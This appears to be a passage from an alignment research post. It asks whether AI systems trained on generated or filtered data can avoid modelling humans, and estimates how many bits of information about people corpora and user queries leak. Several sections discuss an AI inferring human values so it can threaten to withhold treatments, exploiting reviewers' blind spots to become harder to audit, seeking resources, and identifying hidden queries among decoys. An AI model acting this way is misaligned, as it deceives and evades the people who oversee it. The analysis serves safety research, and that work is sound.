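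The remaining slices also need to be randomized in the right way. A developer who wants a system to design small logic circuits might make practice problems by filling in truth tables at random. A table for eight inputs has 256 rows, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible tables. Circuits of 15 gates can produce at most 2¹⁹⁴ of them, because each gate is one of 16 types and takes each of its two inputs from at most 22 places. Fewer than one random table in 10¹⁸ has a circuit that small. Yet 13 gates are enough to check whether two four-bit numbers add up to 16 or more, the sort of operation processors do constantly.

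A system trained on random tables would spend nearly all its time on functions that have no neat design. A better generator would assemble random circuits, and the task would be to find a smaller circuit that computes the same function. Bloem's method also relies on the fact that random computations produce patterns that random output lacks. The change introduces only a few bits of human choice, but somebody has to notice that it is needed.

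The post's author replied that performance might indeed be a big concern, but that it was still worth collecting data on how much a boxed system can do. That seems right as a research plan, though it gives up any claim that no performance is lost. To measure the loss, a developer could train three identical networks, one on human-chosen problems, one on a thinned version of the same problems, and one on generated problems. All three would get the same computing budget and be tested on the same fixed set of real engineering tasks. The loss from each cleaner corpus would be the number of human-chosen records that must be added for its network to match the first.

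The loss of usefulness will probably vary a lot between fields. Random reactions improved Jia and colleagues' predictions about crystals, so usefulness increased on their test. Wernhard's plain enumeration reached only 554 of 1,374 human theorems in a very simple logic. Nobody has published a comparable figure for processor design.

### Is avoiding human models worth the cost?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether a safer but less capable system is worth building. Those in favour think a very capable system that works on physics may be much easier to align than one that has to reason about people. Their main argument is that the physics system would be easier to oversee. If a system is supposed to have no model of people, engineers can treat any sign of one as a warning. With good enough tools for inspecting networks, they might learn to tell reasoning about people from reasoning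 about physics. It would be much harder to tell harmless reasoning about people from the early stages of manipulation.

Opponents are more optimistic about oversight, and they point out that good oversight teaches a system about people. Engineers who check only results can use a test that has little to do with human judgement, such as whether a proof is valid. Engineers who also correct how a system reasons reveal what they consider good reasoning. For a physics system, those corrections could be the main source of information about people. Withholding them makes training harder, because the system has to discover how to reason by trial and error. It might also learn to reason in a way nobody understands. Supporters accept the risk of incomprehensible reasoning, but they think it is different enough from the risk of manipulation to deserve separate work.

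The benefit of avoiding human models also depends on how capable the system becomes. A moderately superhuman system that has never represented people would struggle to deceive them. A far more capable system with its own goals might study the outside world to get resources, and quickly learn about people. Avoiding human models would then only delay the danger. Supporters intend it as a temporary measure. They hope that technical work alone might produce something that makes the next step safer, such as better brain scanning, though they think this is fairly unlikely.

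A stronger criticism is that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. On this view, the most useful systems will be those that receive and correctly interpret the most bits. Receiving that many bits amounts to understanding people well, so the usefulness of a system without a human model will always be limited.

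This is convincing for a personal assistant, which has to satisfy wishes that nobody has written down. It is less convincing for tasks with a short specification, such as playing Go or writing a proof for a proof checker, which accepts or rejects it regardless of people's opinions. A few thousand bits may completely define success at these tasks, in which case knowing more about people would not improve the result. Critics allow a partial exception for tools with formal specifications, but expect them to be of limited use. The remaining dispute is over how many valuable tasks people can specify this way, and the processor example suggests that they can't do so for large engineering projects.

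### What users reveal when they ask a question

A system trained on perfectly neutral problems still has to receive a real problem before it is any use. A request for a molecule that blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite reveals an interest in malaria, whatever the corpus contained. If *Q* is the question, then

*I*(*H*;*D*,*Q*) ≤ *I*(*H*;*D*) + the entropy of *Q*.

The question can add at most its entropy to what the corpus reveals about people. Choosing one target from a catalogue of 1,000 adds at most ten bits. A 600-character request in English could add several hundred bits, since English carries very roughly one bit per character. The request could also supply a hypothesis the system lacked, such as the existence of malaria.

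Information in a question is easier to contain than information in a corpus. If the developer freezes the weights and clears the system's memory after each answer, the system can't combine what it learns from different users' questions. Stating questions formally also helps, because "Find a molecule that fits this shape" reveals less than an explanation of who is ill.

The protection ends if the developer later trains the system on users' questions or on which answers they accepted. Each acceptance or rejection can carry up to one bit of information about human judgement.

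Users might also hide a real question among decoys. Suppose a chemist submits the real target with 99 others drawn at random from a catalogue of 10,000. From that list alone, the system has a one in 100 chance of picking out the target. But if the chemist submits the same target the next day with new decoys, only about one of the first 99 is likely to appear again, and after a third day the target will almost certainly be the only one on every list. A system that stores the lists can find it by comparing them. Using the same decoys every time avoids this, but every follow-up question then takes 100 times as much work.

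### Would selection help a system manipulate people?

Knowing what people study is only a small part of knowing how to manipulate them. A manipulative system has to represent that somebody reads its answers, what that reader wants and which false claims the reader would accept. The choice of topics is mainly evidence of what people want. From four hundred antimalarials in the data, a capable system might infer that people would value a better treatment, and so what it could offer them or threaten to withhold. It would not learn from them how chemists check a proposed treatment or which mistakes they overlook.

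Other parts of the selection signal reveal more about human judgement. Short lemmas may suggest that mathematicians struggle to follow long arguments, and crowded scaffolds may suggest that chemists copy each other. A system seems unlikely to build much persuasive skill from such hints alone, though nobody seems to have measured this. The hints might be more useful to a system that later gets access to people's writing.

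The more serious case is a corpus that contains only what people have approved. Suppose 5% of the programs submitted to a project run a loop once too often, and another 5% produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. If reviewers catch 10% of the loop errors and 90% of the oversized numbers, loop errors will be nine times as common as oversized numbers among the accepted programs. A reader can work out what reviewers miss if they know that programmers make both errors equally often. Otherwise, they might equally conclude that programmers rarely produce oversized numbers.

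A system could exploit the reviewers' blind spot without making that inference. If it imitates the accepted programs, 90% of its errors will be loop errors, so reviewers will miss about 82% of its errors, compared with 50% in ordinary submissions. This makes the system harder to audit, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's original worry, yet a search inside it for a model of people might find nothing. The practical standard, which requires that a system form no usable model of people, therefore doesn't rule out this problem.

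A developer can avoid this by admitting programs that pass automatic tests and proofs that a checker accepts, instead of using human approval to decide what enters the corpus. People still choose the tests, but that takes far fewer decisions than thousands of individual reviews. Including rejected programs would also help, as long as the corpus doesn't mark which ones people rejected.

Experimenters could measure the effect by adapting the paired-corpus test. Two simulated reviewers with different blind spots would filter the same submissions, and a separate model would be trained on what each reviewer accepted. If each reviewer misses more of its own model's errors than the other reviewer does, selection by approval has made the models harder to audit. A third model, trained on every submission, would show how much of the effect the developer can remove.

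### Four decisions

A sensible rule, though only a judgement, is to accept evidence of what people study when a task can't be done without it, but to be much stricter about evidence of how they judge results. The table applies this rule to four cases, and the discussion below separates the measured results in its last column from the judgements.

| Case | Standard attainable | Method | Signal left | Ability lost |
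|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game | Strict, once the rules are given | Self-play from random weights | The choice of game, at most ten bits for one of 1,000 games | None within the game; everything outside it |
| Random formal logic | Budgeted | A generator fixed in advance and a proof checker | About 28 bits of settings, besides the software | Knowing which theorems matter, and many harder proofs |
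| Simulated mechanics | Budgeted | Random shapes, with wide ranges for gravity and friction | About 48 bits of settings, besides the software | Real materials, manufacturing and anything that has to fit a person |
| Drug design | Practical, and only if the system passes tests | Procedural training first, then measured molecules | Diseases, human biology and the history of research | Little if the developer keeps the measurements; most of the task otherwise |

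Self-play makes the strict standard achievable for the board game. The developer has to choose the training settings without regard to what people like, or count them as a few more bits of signal. If even the choice of game seems too revealing, a public random source can pick the board size and rules from a large family of games. AlphaZero is good evidence that a system loses nothing at Go by never seeing a human game. This signal seems negligible, and the developer should accept it. However, learning to play Go well does not equip a system for other work, such as designing a bridge.

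For logic, the 28 bits come from picking one of 1,000 sets of axioms (10 bits), three limits with 32 options each (15 bits) and one of eight filters (3 bits). The axioms would need to be about as simple as those used by Ota and colleagues, whose program covered 30% of its textbook problems. That 30% is the best available measure of the loss, but it comes from a very small field. A user can give such a system a statement and check the proof automatically, so neither the system nor the audit needs information about why the statement matters to anyone. We would accept this signal for proving stated theorems. A developer who also wants the system to choose interesting theorems would need a filter, and we would advise against one trained on human ratings.

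Simulated mechanics is davidad's example. Twelve settings, such as the number of objects, their sizes and how much they bend, carry at most 48 bits if each has 16 options. Fixing gravity at its strength on Earth would reveal something about where the choosers live, so the generator should draw it from a wide range, and the user can supply the real value later. The system could then learn how objects fall, collide and bend. It wouldn't learn that a door handle has to fit a hand, so the user would have to supply the measurements. It would also learn any errors in how the simulator models friction. None of the experiments described above trained an engineering system this way, so the size of the loss is a guess. It is probably modest for predicting how a given structure moves and large for deciding what to build. It seems best to accept the signal and have people write the specification.

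Drug design can't meet a strict limit on how much the data reveals about people. A drug has to work in a human body, so the training data must include human proteins and the doses that harm people. Choosing the molecules at random would not change that, because somebody still chose which proteins to measure. Even a few thousand measurements are enough to reveal a good deal about which diseases people treat. In our judgement, a developer can accept this signal because it is mostly evidence about bodies and illnesses. Doctors' ratings, sales figures and regulators' decisions should stay out of the data because they reveal how people judge a treatment. The developer should also test whether the trained system has learned a model of humans, and keep users' questions out of later training.

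If those tests find a model of people, the developer can fall back on a narrower system that learns only from simulated physics and randomly chosen reactions. This system could predict whether a molecule fits a given shape or how to make the molecule, while chemists chose the target and tested for harm. The developer would lose whatever a system could have learned by comparing known drugs, and nobody has measured how useful that is.
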